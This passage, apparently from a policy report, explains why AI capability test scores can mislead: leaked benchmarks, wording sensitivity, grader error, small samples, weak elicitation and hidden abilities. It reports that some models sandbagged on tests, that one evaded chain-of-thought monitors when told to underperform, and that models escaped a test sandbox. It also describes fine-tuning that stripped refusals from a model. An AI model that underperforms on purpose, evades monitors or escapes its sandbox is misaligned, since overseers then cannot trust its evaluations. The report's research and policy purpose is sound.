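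METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and other scores OpenAI had shared, that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. Anyone who cites only the 11.3 hours would leave out both METR's doubts about the figures and its conclusion.

Testers can reduce cheating by closing loopholes, stating the rules clearly and reading transcripts. Sealing off the test computer also helps but can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into an outside company's systems. Angulo and colleagues note that accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key, and that some of the transcripts had been altered.

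### Why benchmarks age

Even a sound, secret test loses value as models improve. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express this as a formula for how well a question separates the leading models:

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

θ is the question's difficulty and c is the ability of the best models. The function φ is largest when the two are equal, because a question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, does not help to compare the models. The last term, z, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the question has become, either because it leaked or because developers have trained for that style of test. For example, a question of ideal difficulty loses 30% of its value when z is 0.3.

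Attaching a legal consequence to a score gives developers a stronger reason to train for the test and a reason to lobby for tests that suit their models. Training for the test inflates scores even if nobody copies a question. Replacement questions get more expensive as models improve, because fewer people can write them. A legislature that funds a test once and never renews it should expect the results to become less informative.

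The argument is theoretical, and its conclusions follow from relationships that Esposito and Zhang assume. Their data come from micro1, a firm that supplies expert evaluators, and show what such experts earn but don't measure how quickly benchmarks lose their usefulness. The rapid rise in scores on SWE-bench Pro fits their account, but much of it could equally be real progress.

### Public tests or secret ones?

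If a regulator publishes the test questions, anyone can look for mistakes, but the questions will leak into training data and developers can prepare for them. If it keeps them secret, outsiders have to trust whoever runs the test. OpenAI, for example, funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of the problems, and outsiders have no direct way to check what difference that makes. In Angulo and colleagues' analysis, secrecy stops a model from training on the questions themselves but leaves the other routes open.

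Esposito and Zhang propose keeping the live questions secret and publishing everything else: who governs the test, how they choose the experts who write it, how they check for contamination and when they retire questions. This seems a sensible compromise, but publishing procedures would not by itself have revealed FrontierMath's errors, so someone independent still has to inspect the live questions in confidence. The regulator could also publish questions after retiring them, so outsiders can at least check past results.

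Developers could also disclose more about each score. Angulo and colleagues propose a short form covering, among other things, how hard the testers tried to elicit the model's ability and what they did about each route of contamination. "Unknown" is an allowed answer, and it is often the only honest one for a closed model. They had coders examine existing reports and papers, none of which addressed every route. The coders often disagreed about which parts of the form applied, so the exact disclosure rates are uncertain.

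## How far do wording and chance move a score?

A score can change even when the model and the task stay the same. The model may respond differently to a reworded question, a grader may mark the same answer differently, or the model may succeed on one run and fail on the next.

### Two versions of one prompt

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, showed how large prompt sensitivity could be, even when only the format changed. In one of their tasks, a model read a short passage and had to say which of four kinds of stereotype it concerned: gender, profession, race or religion. The researchers tried many formats, including these two:

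| Format of the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| passage:[text], then on a new line answer: | 4.3% |
| passage [text], then on a new line answer | 82.6% |

The only difference is two colons. Random guessing would score about 25%, so with the colons the model did much worse than guessing.

This was an extreme case, from a small open model called Llama 2 7B. Across tasks and models, the median gap between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 percentage points. But bigger models also had some large gaps. Llama 2 13B had gaps of up to 76 points, and GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Testers could not solve the problem by agreeing on one good format, because a format that suited one model often did not suit another.

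### How much came from the scoring rules?

Those models are now several generations old, and later research suggests that the way testers scored answers caused much of the variation. With multiple-choice questions, testers often take the option the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, instead of reading what it writes. With written answers, a program may look for an exact phrase and reject a correct answer that uses other words.

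In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, with each question presented in 12 formats. They scored the answers first with the usual rules and then with a second language model, which saw the correct answer and judged whether the response meant the same thing. On one set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across formats fell from 28 points under the usual rules to 0.5 points with the model as judge. The average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different formats rose from 0.30 to 0.92. Better rules can also reduce this variation. On a mathematics benchmark whose scoring program recognised equivalent expressions, scores were about as stable as with the model judge.

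Sclar and colleagues mostly used the probability method, so their largest swings probably overstate how much the models' abilities depended on format. Nobody can say by how much, because Hua and colleagues tested different models on different tasks. The method is still a problem in larger models. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that giving credit for the best paraphrase of each answer narrowed the gap between English and Spanish scores, including in four large open models.

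An average score can also stay stable while individual answers change. When Hua and colleagues had people mark a sample of the responses, 73% of questions got the same mark in all 12 formats. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, only 52% did. The researchers see this as evidence of stability, which is true of average scores because gains and losses largely cancel out. It is less reassuring to a regulator who cares about one particular answer, such as whether the model will explain a step in making a toxin.

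Newer models' scores still depend somewhat on wording. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers. Typos, odd spacing and similar changes to words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 6.5 points on average, while paraphrases lowered it by 0.4. GPT-5 lost 9.3 points from the first kind of change and 5.7 from paraphrases, though the researchers ran it with minimal reasoning, which probably made it weaker than the version most people use. A single type of change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

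These drops are probably overestimates. Each one is measured from the original score to the score under the most damaging change of its kind, and the researchers ran each version only once. Because of chance, the lowest of several runs will usually be below the original score even if wording has no effect. Still, a drop of several points on questions that people can easily read shows that the 2023 problem has shrunk but not disappeared.

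There is less evidence about agents. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models five paraphrases of each task in two benchmarks, one of general assistance and one of customer service. Some models handled the paraphrases much worse than others, and the newest models were generally only modestly better than older ones. Most models coped well when the researchers made their tools fail, so an agent that can recover from a tool failure may still do worse when an instruction is reworded.

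### Can the grader be trusted?

Using a language model as a judge avoids rigid scoring rules, but the judge's verdicts can also depend on wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) notes that a judge can agree well with humans on average and still change its verdict on individual answers when someone rewords its instructions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two small models that had to choose the better of two responses. After a rewording, one kept its usual preference on eight of ten questions and the other on seven. Ten questions are too few to give a reliable rate. These judges also had a harder task than the judges used by Hua and colleagues, which could compare each response with a correct answer.

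The raw percentage of agreement between a grader and a careful human can be very misleading. Suppose a model fails 90% of its attempts. A broken grader that always reports failure would agree with the human 90% of the time. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, and the broken grader gets (0.9 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 0.

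*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) collects evidence on graders in agent tests. In one preprint it cites, a program that searched answers for a set phrase agreed with human graders hardly more often than chance would predict (kappa of 0.049). A single language model reached a kappa of 0.567 and a panel of three only 0.432, while two humans agreed with each other at 0.835. Adding more model judges therefore won't necessarily help, though these figures come from one benchmark and don't establish how good such graders are in general.

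Human graders can disagree badly too. In another study Caban cites, three certified psychiatrists rating AI responses about mental health agreed less than they would have by chance. He takes this as a sign that nobody had defined a good response clearly enough to measure it.

A fixed rule gives the same verdict on the same answer every time, but that verdict can be wrong. A program that looks for "Paris" would accept "Paris is not the capital" as an answer to a question about the capital of France. In one customer-service benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks.

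Grading errors matter most when success is rare. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts, and the grader catches 90% of the successes but also passes 4% of the failures. The reported success rate is

0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 4% = 8.3%

and nearly half of the reported successes are false. People can correct this by reading every transcript that the grader passed, but finding the successes it missed means reading a sample of the failures as well.

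Published papers often give too little information to judge the grading. Caban examined 55 papers on agent evaluation and related grading methods, and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. He chose the papers to illustrate different failures, and five involved no grading, so that share can't be generalized to the whole field. He used three language models to check his work. Their answers largely matched his on which statistic each paper reported, but 8% to 10% of the quotations in their supporting evidence did not appear in the papers.

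### The margin of error

Even with fixed wording and perfect grading, the same model can get different results. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times with the same prompt and, where providers allowed it, turned off the setting that makes a model choose its words partly at random. Agents that solved a task on one run still often failed it on another. The choice of tasks is another source of chance, because a different set of equally suitable tasks would have given a somewhat different score.

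The *standard error* measures how much a score would typically vary for these reasons. For a pass rate p on n independent tasks, with one attempt at each, it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model solves 18 of 100 tasks, the standard error of its score is √(0.18 × 0.82/100), or 3.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so it runs from about 10.5% to 25.5%. If testers repeated the test many times with fresh tasks, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the model's true pass rate.

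Suppose a law restricts models that can solve at least 20% of such tasks. The score is below 20%, but its interval includes 20%, so the test cannot show whether the model is above or below the limit. Someone has to decide in advance whether the law restricts a model when the result is this uncertain. A larger test would narrow the interval, but halving its width takes four times as many tasks. If the score were 18%, the test would need about 1,400 tasks for the interval to exclude 20%.

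The formula also assumes that success on one task says nothing about success on another. Suppose the 100 tasks come from 20 practice networks, with five tasks on each. A model that understands one network may solve all five of its tasks, so the test contains less information than 100 separate tasks would. Statisticians multiply the squared standard error by

1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of tasks in each group and r is the correlation between results within a group. With m = 5 and r = 0.5, the multiplier is 3. The interval widens to between 5% and 31%, as if the test had only 33 independent tasks.

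Comparisons between two models can be more precise than either score alone. Suppose Model A solves 25 of 100 tasks and Model B solves 18. If they took different tests, the interval for the seven-point difference would run from about −4 to 18 points, so B might be the better model. Now suppose they took the same test. Both solved 17 of the tasks, only A solved another eight, and only B solved one more. The interval for the difference is then about 1 to 13 points. It is narrower because the luck of getting easy or hard tasks affects both models and mostly cancels out.

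None of these intervals accounts for changes in wording. Sclar and colleagues compared Llama 2 13B with the larger 70B version on the same examples in different formats. In about 14% of cases, changing the format turned a lead of at least two points for one model into a lead of at least two points for the other. Both results were statistically significant in 76% of those reversals, so a regulator who saw only one result could not have told from its significance that another format would reverse it.

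### What NIST recommends

In February 2026 NIST published a technical report on these problems, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The agency's announcement, *New Report*, distinguishes two things a score might mean: *benchmark accuracy*, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, and *generalized accuracy*, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

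Benchmark accuracy is a model's accuracy on the 100 practice networks, and generalized accuracy is its accuracy across the wider population of networks. Generalized accuracy is more relevant to a law about hacking ability, but estimates of it are more uncertain because the testers might have chosen different questions. NIST found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Running each question more often improves both estimates, but for generalized accuracy it cannot fully replace adding new questions.

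NIST also demonstrates a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the AI models' abilities and the difficulty of each question together. On 22 AI models and three benchmarks, this method often gave narrower intervals than simple averages did. It requires more assumptions about the data, some of which evaluators can check. NIST does not claim that one formula suits every evaluation, but it wants evaluators to state which kind of accuracy they are estimating and what they have assumed.

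Even so, a confidence interval does not include the error that comes from an unrepresentative set of tasks.

### When a model never succeeds

The standard-error formula breaks down when a model fails every attempt. With p = 0 it gives a standard error of zero, as if 30 failures proved that the model could never succeed. A better approach is to ask how high the success rate could be before 30 straight failures became very unlikely. If "very unlikely" means a 5% chance, the upper limit comes from

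(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05

which gives p = 9.5%. The test is therefore compatible with a model that succeeds almost one time in ten.

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of failing all 30 runs, so it would usually pass a test that required zero successes. But someone who makes 200 attempts with the same model has an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

Testers would need 299 runs without a success to conclude, at the same 5% standard, that the success rate is below 1%. Even that would not rule out success by the attacker with 200 attempts. To show that such an attacker has less than a 5% chance of succeeding, they would need about 11,700 runs without a success, which few testing budgets would allow for a long agent task.

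These calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which may not be true of real attempts. Suppose the 1% rate arises because the model always breaks into one network in a hundred and never breaks into the others. Someone who attacks one of the secure networks 200 times will fail every time, but someone who attacks 200 networks chosen at random still has an 87% chance of breaking into at least one. Attackers may also learn from their failures, which raises their chances, or alert the target, which lowers them.

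Testers can find out which pattern applies by running each task several times and publishing the results for each task. NIST gives an example in which models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning questions. On word problems about tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On questions about logical arguments, their results varied more between attempts at the same question, so repeated attempts would probably do more to make that score precise.

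## How hard must testers try to bring out what a model can do?

Three hundred failed attempts prove little if the testers gave the model a clumsy prompt or stopped it too early. Testers guard against this through elicitation, the effort to bring out what a model can do, and a law that relies on tests has to settle how much elicitation is enough. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. A test with simple prompts might show what a curious teenager could get from the model, but not what a criminal gang that employs a programmer could.

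### Prompts, examples and tools

The easiest way to bring out more of a model's ability is to rewrite the prompt, for instance by explaining the task more clearly or telling the model to work in steps. Adding a few solved examples takes little more work, and anyone with an ordinary account can do both. Giving the model tools, such as a web browser or a command line, is harder because the tester has to connect them, and some models need extra training before they use a tool well.

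Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated what such methods add. They expressed each gain as

compute-equivalent gain = C′/C

where C is the computing power that went into training the model, and C′ is what the developer would have needed to get the same improvement from training alone. A gain of 5 means that the method helped as much as five times the training.

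| Method | Gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples | Over 26 on one language benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Telling the model to reason in steps | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times higher |
| Training the model to use a web browser | Over 13 on question answering | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
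| A harness that lets the model plan and learn from mistakes | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times higher |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's experiments and don't have high confidence in any single one, and many of the gains apply to only one kind of task. The figures are also old. Developers now train many models to reason before they answer, so adding "think step by step" to a prompt will probably help much less than the table suggests.

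### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

A better harness can matter more than any prompt. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one called the Provider Adapter.

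The harnesses differ in what the model retains. The standard one gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense the record of the game when it grows too long.

OpenAI had run into this problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI obviously wants high scores, but ARC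 Prize's own runs of Astra point the same way:

| How much Astra was set to reason | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning turned off than in the standard harness with reasoning at maximum, and it cost less.

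The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing Astra with other companies' models under equal conditions. The 99.9% score shows what Astra can do with memory features that any paying programmer can switch on, so it is more relevant to a law about misuse. Both scores show only what Astra has done on one set of games, which have fixed rules and a definite end. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

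Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

A good harness helps partly by making the model faster. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compared two harnesses on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model completes by typing commands. Under the usual time limits, OpenAI's models scored much higher with OpenAI's own harness, Codex, than with Terminus-2. Extending the limits, to as much as 32 times the original, closed most of the gap.

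### Larger computing budgets

Testers usually limit how long a model can work on a task. They often set the limit in *tokens*, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Raising the limit costs more money but doesn't require special access.

In March 2026 AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported experiments that it had run alongside Irregular, a security company. About 8% of AISI's hacking tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate:

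success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

Here b is the gain from doubling the number of tokens. Going from 25 to 50 million tokens therefore adds about as much as going from 2.5 to 5 million, but takes ten times as many additional tokens.

A single run was still cheap, at about $10 on average and never more than $60, but many repeated runs are expensive. At $10 a run, the 299 failures needed to show that a success rate is below 1% would cost about $3,000 for one task, and the 11,700 needed for the attacker with 200 attempts would cost $117,000. The actual cost would probably be higher, because a model that never succeeds tends to use up its whole budget.

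Later in the year, AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated the time horizon of the leading models on narrow hacking tasks, at an 80% success rate. The estimate was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Progress over the past year also looked about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so the token limit affects estimates of how fast models are improving as well as how capable they are.

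A small token budget hides a model's ability on the hardest tasks first, because tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Lyptus Research found a similar effect. GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon at 50% success rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget rose from two to ten million tokens, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

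Nobody has found the point at which the strongest models stop improving with more tokens. When AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on simulated networks, the model's performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens.

More computing does not help on every task. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see if it succeeds. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised success on capture-the-flag exercises but did not meaningfully improve results on a test of defensive security work. If that holds more widely, testing with a small budget would underestimate how useful a model is to attackers more than how useful it is to defenders.

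A low limit is sometimes justified. AISI sets a limit of 2.5 million tokens in the tests it uses to track progress over time, because without it the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. AISI accepts that this limit and its simple harness understate what models can do, in exchange for comparable results. A developer that used the same setup to claim that its model lacked an ability would be misusing it.

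### Repeated attempts and human help

Testers can also let a model try several times and keep the best result. This needs no special access either, but ten attempts cost ten times as much as one. The best result is a fair measure only if a user could also tell which attempt was best. A criminal learns at once whether a break-in worked, but a novice with ten different plans for growing a virus may be unable to tell which is right. In that case, a test that counts any correct plan as a success would overstate how much the model helps.

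Human helpers can clear incidental obstacles such as CAPTCHAs, which mainly takes staff time. Someone has to read the transcript and judge whether each obstacle was incidental. A crashed tool clearly is, unlike a wrong inference about a chemical reaction. It is harder to classify a model that runs out of budget because it double-checks everything, since the same habit may help it succeed at another task. Testers should record every intervention.

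### OpenAI's worst-case test

The last two methods change the model itself. Testers can train it to stop refusing requests, which produces what developers call a "helpful-only" version, or train it to be good at the dangerous task. Anyone with enough skill can do either to an open-weight model, one whose internal numbers the public can download. For a closed model, outside testers depend on the developer to supply the altered version or let them train one.

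OpenAI tried both methods on its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, before releasing it in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing power, who could improve an existing model but not build one like it from scratch.

The testers first used reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards chosen behaviour, to make the model comply with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and gave it specialised data, including laboratory instructions with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and blocked the websites that held solutions.

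The biology scores rose substantially on many tests. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the experts, who scored about 20%. The altered model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions. Training hardly changed the hacking results. On professional-level challenges the improvement was within the margin of error, and on simulated networks every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them at least once.

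OpenAI compared these results with those of o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. The altered gpt-oss was one point better than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and worse on the rest, and it never beat o3 at hacking. The comparison contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This is a much better basis for that decision than a count of refusals, because it tests the model an attacker could make. But Wallace and colleagues concede that they may not have reached the model's full ability. Their training sets were fairly small, their harness was simple, and they did not put back the biological knowledge OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Their hacking result may also not carry over to newer models. They blamed most failures on poor general skills, such as managing time and tools, and AISI's experiments suggest that models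 released since November 2025 make much better use of long runs.

### AISI's protocol

Because elicitation is partly a craft, two competent teams can get different scores from the same model. AISI wrote its protocol to make its own teams' work more consistent. The post that summarises it groups the steps by purpose. In the order a tester would take them, with details from the later guidance of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, they are roughly these:

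1. Measure a baseline, so that there is something to compare each improvement with.
2. Decide how to analyse the results, and try the experiment on a small scale.
3. Divide the tasks into three sets with no overlap. The International Network suggests two to five tasks for exploring, 70% to 80% for tuning the setup and 20% to 30% for the final score.
4. Tune the setup. Fix glaring failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and keep trying prompting techniques until none is left that might help.
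5. Run the final set once the tuning is over.
6. Write up the results in a standard format, including the changes that did not help.

The third step stops testers from tuning their prompts on the same questions that produce the score, which would overstate what the model can do. The International Network calls such tuning one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. But the step also leaves fewer tasks for the final score, which makes the score less precise. If a tester has 100 tasks and holds back 25 for the final score, a result of 18% has a standard error of 7.7 percentage points, compared with 3.8 if all 100 had counted. The International Network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb, and a tester with thousands of tasks can tune on a much smaller share.

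A regulator could check from the records whether a team followed these steps, but would find it harder to judge how well it carried them out. AISI treats the norms for the more creative parts of elicitation as still evolving.

### What developers disclose

Few developers publish enough for anyone to attempt such a check. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, used the standard in the EU Code to compare what eight developers had disclosed about their elicitation methods.

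The entry is "Not Mentioned" for five of the eight companies (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud). Anthropic reported the most for its tests on biological and chemical weapons, where it used a helpful-only model, gave it tools, and rewrote prompts after studying the model's failures. Google DeepMind reported how many attempts it allowed, such as 10 to 50 for its hacking tests. OpenAI reported 12 attempts at each hacking challenge. It also said it had used helpful-only models, harnesses and better prompts where relevant, but did not specify in which tests.

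The comparison is weak evidence of how hard any of these companies tried, because a company may have used methods it didn't mention or badly used the ones it listed. It is good evidence of how little an outsider could learn from their publications at the time, though the models it covers, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, have since been replaced.

### Gains after release

Even thorough elicitation can only use the methods that exist on the day of the test. After release, thousands of people write new prompts, tools and harnesses for the same model, and most of these cost very little. In the cases that Davidson and colleagues surveyed, the extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original training, so many people who can't afford to build a leading model could still improve one. People can also combine several methods, and as prices fall, more users can afford large amounts of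 computing.

Claude Opus 5, a recent example, officially scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, but The Next Web reports that it cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims almost the same result with a free harness that lets the model write and run its own programs. However, Strands Agents is advertising its own product, and it tested 25 games, apparently the public ones, while the official score comes from a set that ARC Prize keeps mostly private. The size of the gain is therefore uncertain, although a large gain is plausible given what a change of harness did for Astra.

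Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety margin, which they called a "safety buffer", to allow for such gains. They could not say how large it should be, because nobody knew how much the methods would add when combined. AISI hopes elicitation experiments can help with forecasting, since what a skilled team can get out of a model today may indicate what later models will do with less effort.

### How would anyone measure effort?

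There is no accepted measure of how hard testers tried. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which describes AISI's work, points out that a pass rate alone does not show whether more engineering would help the model complete more tasks, or how much each extra unit of effort would improve the results.

Spending can be a badly misleading measure of how hard testers tried. ARC Prize's most expensive run of Astra cost $49,791 and scored 35.2%, while its best-scoring run cost $18,817. Staff hours have the same weakness, because an expert may fix in ten minutes a problem that a beginner never notices. A list of methods shows what the testers tried but not how well they did it.

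AISI wants evaluators to publish the curve of scores against computing budget. It is also working on "minimum informative budgets", which would be large enough that a bigger budget would no longer let the model solve harder tasks. A regulator could at least ask whether the score was still rising when the test stopped. But a flat curve shows only that more computing would not help with that setup. If a harness keeps wiping the model's memory, the score might level off early and then rise sharply with a better harness.

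Another check is to give a second team the same model and ask that team to beat the first team's score. If the second team succeeds easily, the first did not try hard enough. If it fails, the regulator can be somewhat more confident in the first score, although both teams may have missed the same method. A model that deliberately underperforms could also mislead both teams.

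## Can a model have abilities that testing does not show?

If a model fails to break into any of 40 practice networks, it may lack the ability. It may also be more capable than the test showed, for any of three different reasons.

The testers may not have tried hard enough, for example because they set too small a computing budget. More elicitation can correct that.

A model may not show an ability in testing because its developer trained it to refuse. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) points out that such training often hides a dangerous ability without removing it, so a user who gets past the refusal can use the ability. Testers can avoid this problem by using a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse.

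Finally, the model or its developer may be sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. A developer might want a score below a capability threshold. Greenblatt and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions. A model might sandbag without the developer's knowledge if it recognised the test and had a reason to score badly. Something similar could happen by accident. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a botched attempt to remove dangerous knowledge could leave a model that hides that knowledge during tests.

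Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model *exhibits* a capability if it answers well across typical examples of a task, and *possesses* it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt doesn't count if it supplies the ability itself, as a French dictionary would in a test of French translation. The second definition leaves out abilities that appear only after further training, so a law on open-weight models would need a broader one.

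### Experiments with hidden abilities

With an ordinary model, nobody knows how much ability a test has missed. To work around this, researchers measure a model's ability, train the model to hide it, and then check how much of it each elicitation method recovers.

In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small open models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to answer like much weaker models. The tasks included writing code, solving mathematics problems and answering multiple-choice questions. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password.

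Further training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, while the multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem could also recover performance on others. When the researchers had only poor examples but could recognise a good answer, rewarding good answers still usually recovered most of the ability. They warned that these methods may be unreliable when nobody can supply good examples, as might happen if a model's hidden abilities exceed those of any human expert.

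*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) used concealment that was harder to overcome. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompting failed to recover the hidden ability to write code, but further training succeeded.

### AISI's auditing game

In both experiments the researchers knew which models were hiding something. A regulator's testers would not know, so they could miss a model that was hiding something or wrongly flag an honest one. In late 2025 Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, tested for both errors. One team prepared five models, three of them honest and two that underperformed on some tests unless they received a password. Some models also had harmless quirks, so odd behaviour alone was not proof of sandbagging. A second team tried to identify which models were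 sandbagging, and on which tests.

In the first stage, the testers had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internals. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They caught one sandbagger but missed the other, called Cedar, and wrongly accused all three honest models of sandbagging. They wrote in their report, "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

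One of the models the testers wrongly accused was a copy, padded to look larger, of a small model they already knew to be honest. They expected a large model to do better, so they read its ordinary mistakes as suspicious.

In the second stage, the testers had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training Cedar on one correct answer raised its scores so much that they identified it as a sandbagger. They also correctly cleared one of the honest models. But they cleared Oak, the sandbagger they had caught earlier, because they ran out of time to train it on hacking tasks, the only tasks on which it held back. They judged two of the five models correctly, slightly worse than the average of 2.5 from tossing a coin for each.

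Later analysis showed that training on one correct example would have recovered all the hidden ability in both sandbaggers. However, it would have raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13. An honest model also gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions. A large rise after training therefore doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging, and the size of the rise doesn't measure how much ability the model had hidden.

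Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, without waiting for a reliable way to detect it. That would be enough for a law with a capability threshold, because the regulator needs to know what the model can do, not why it scored badly before. A law that punishes developers for deceiving a regulator would also need evidence that the low score was deliberate.

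### How far these results apply

Researchers built the concealment in each of these experiments, so the results show that a model can hide an ability from competent testers, but not how often models do so unprompted. The auditing game also cannot provide a general detection rate, because both of its sandbagging models came from the same open model and only one team of testers took part.

Concealment that arose naturally might be easier to find, because a model may have to reason about when to underperform, and that reasoning could appear in the transcript. It might also be harder to undo if the model adapted to the testers' efforts. Taylor and colleagues think today's models probably could not reliably underperform on purpose without being detected unless they were specially trained to, but they offer no strong assurance of this.

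There is some evidence of sandbagging without such training. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that models including OpenAI's o1 have strategically underperformed on capability tests. Apollo specialises in testing models for deception. Such tests generally use scenarios designed to tempt the model, so they are a poor guide to how often models sandbag in ordinary evaluations.

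Two results from 2026 make the earlier findings less reassuring. Finke and colleagues built models whose concealment was much harder to break than that of earlier models, even with further training, although enough training still broke it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when OpenAI instructed the model to underperform on tests, it could do so without being caught by monitors designed to detect such sandbagging. Because Astra was following an instruction, this is evidence that it can sandbag undetected, not that it tends to sandbag. The monitors rely heavily on the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond reading it.

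### Can models tell when they are being tested?

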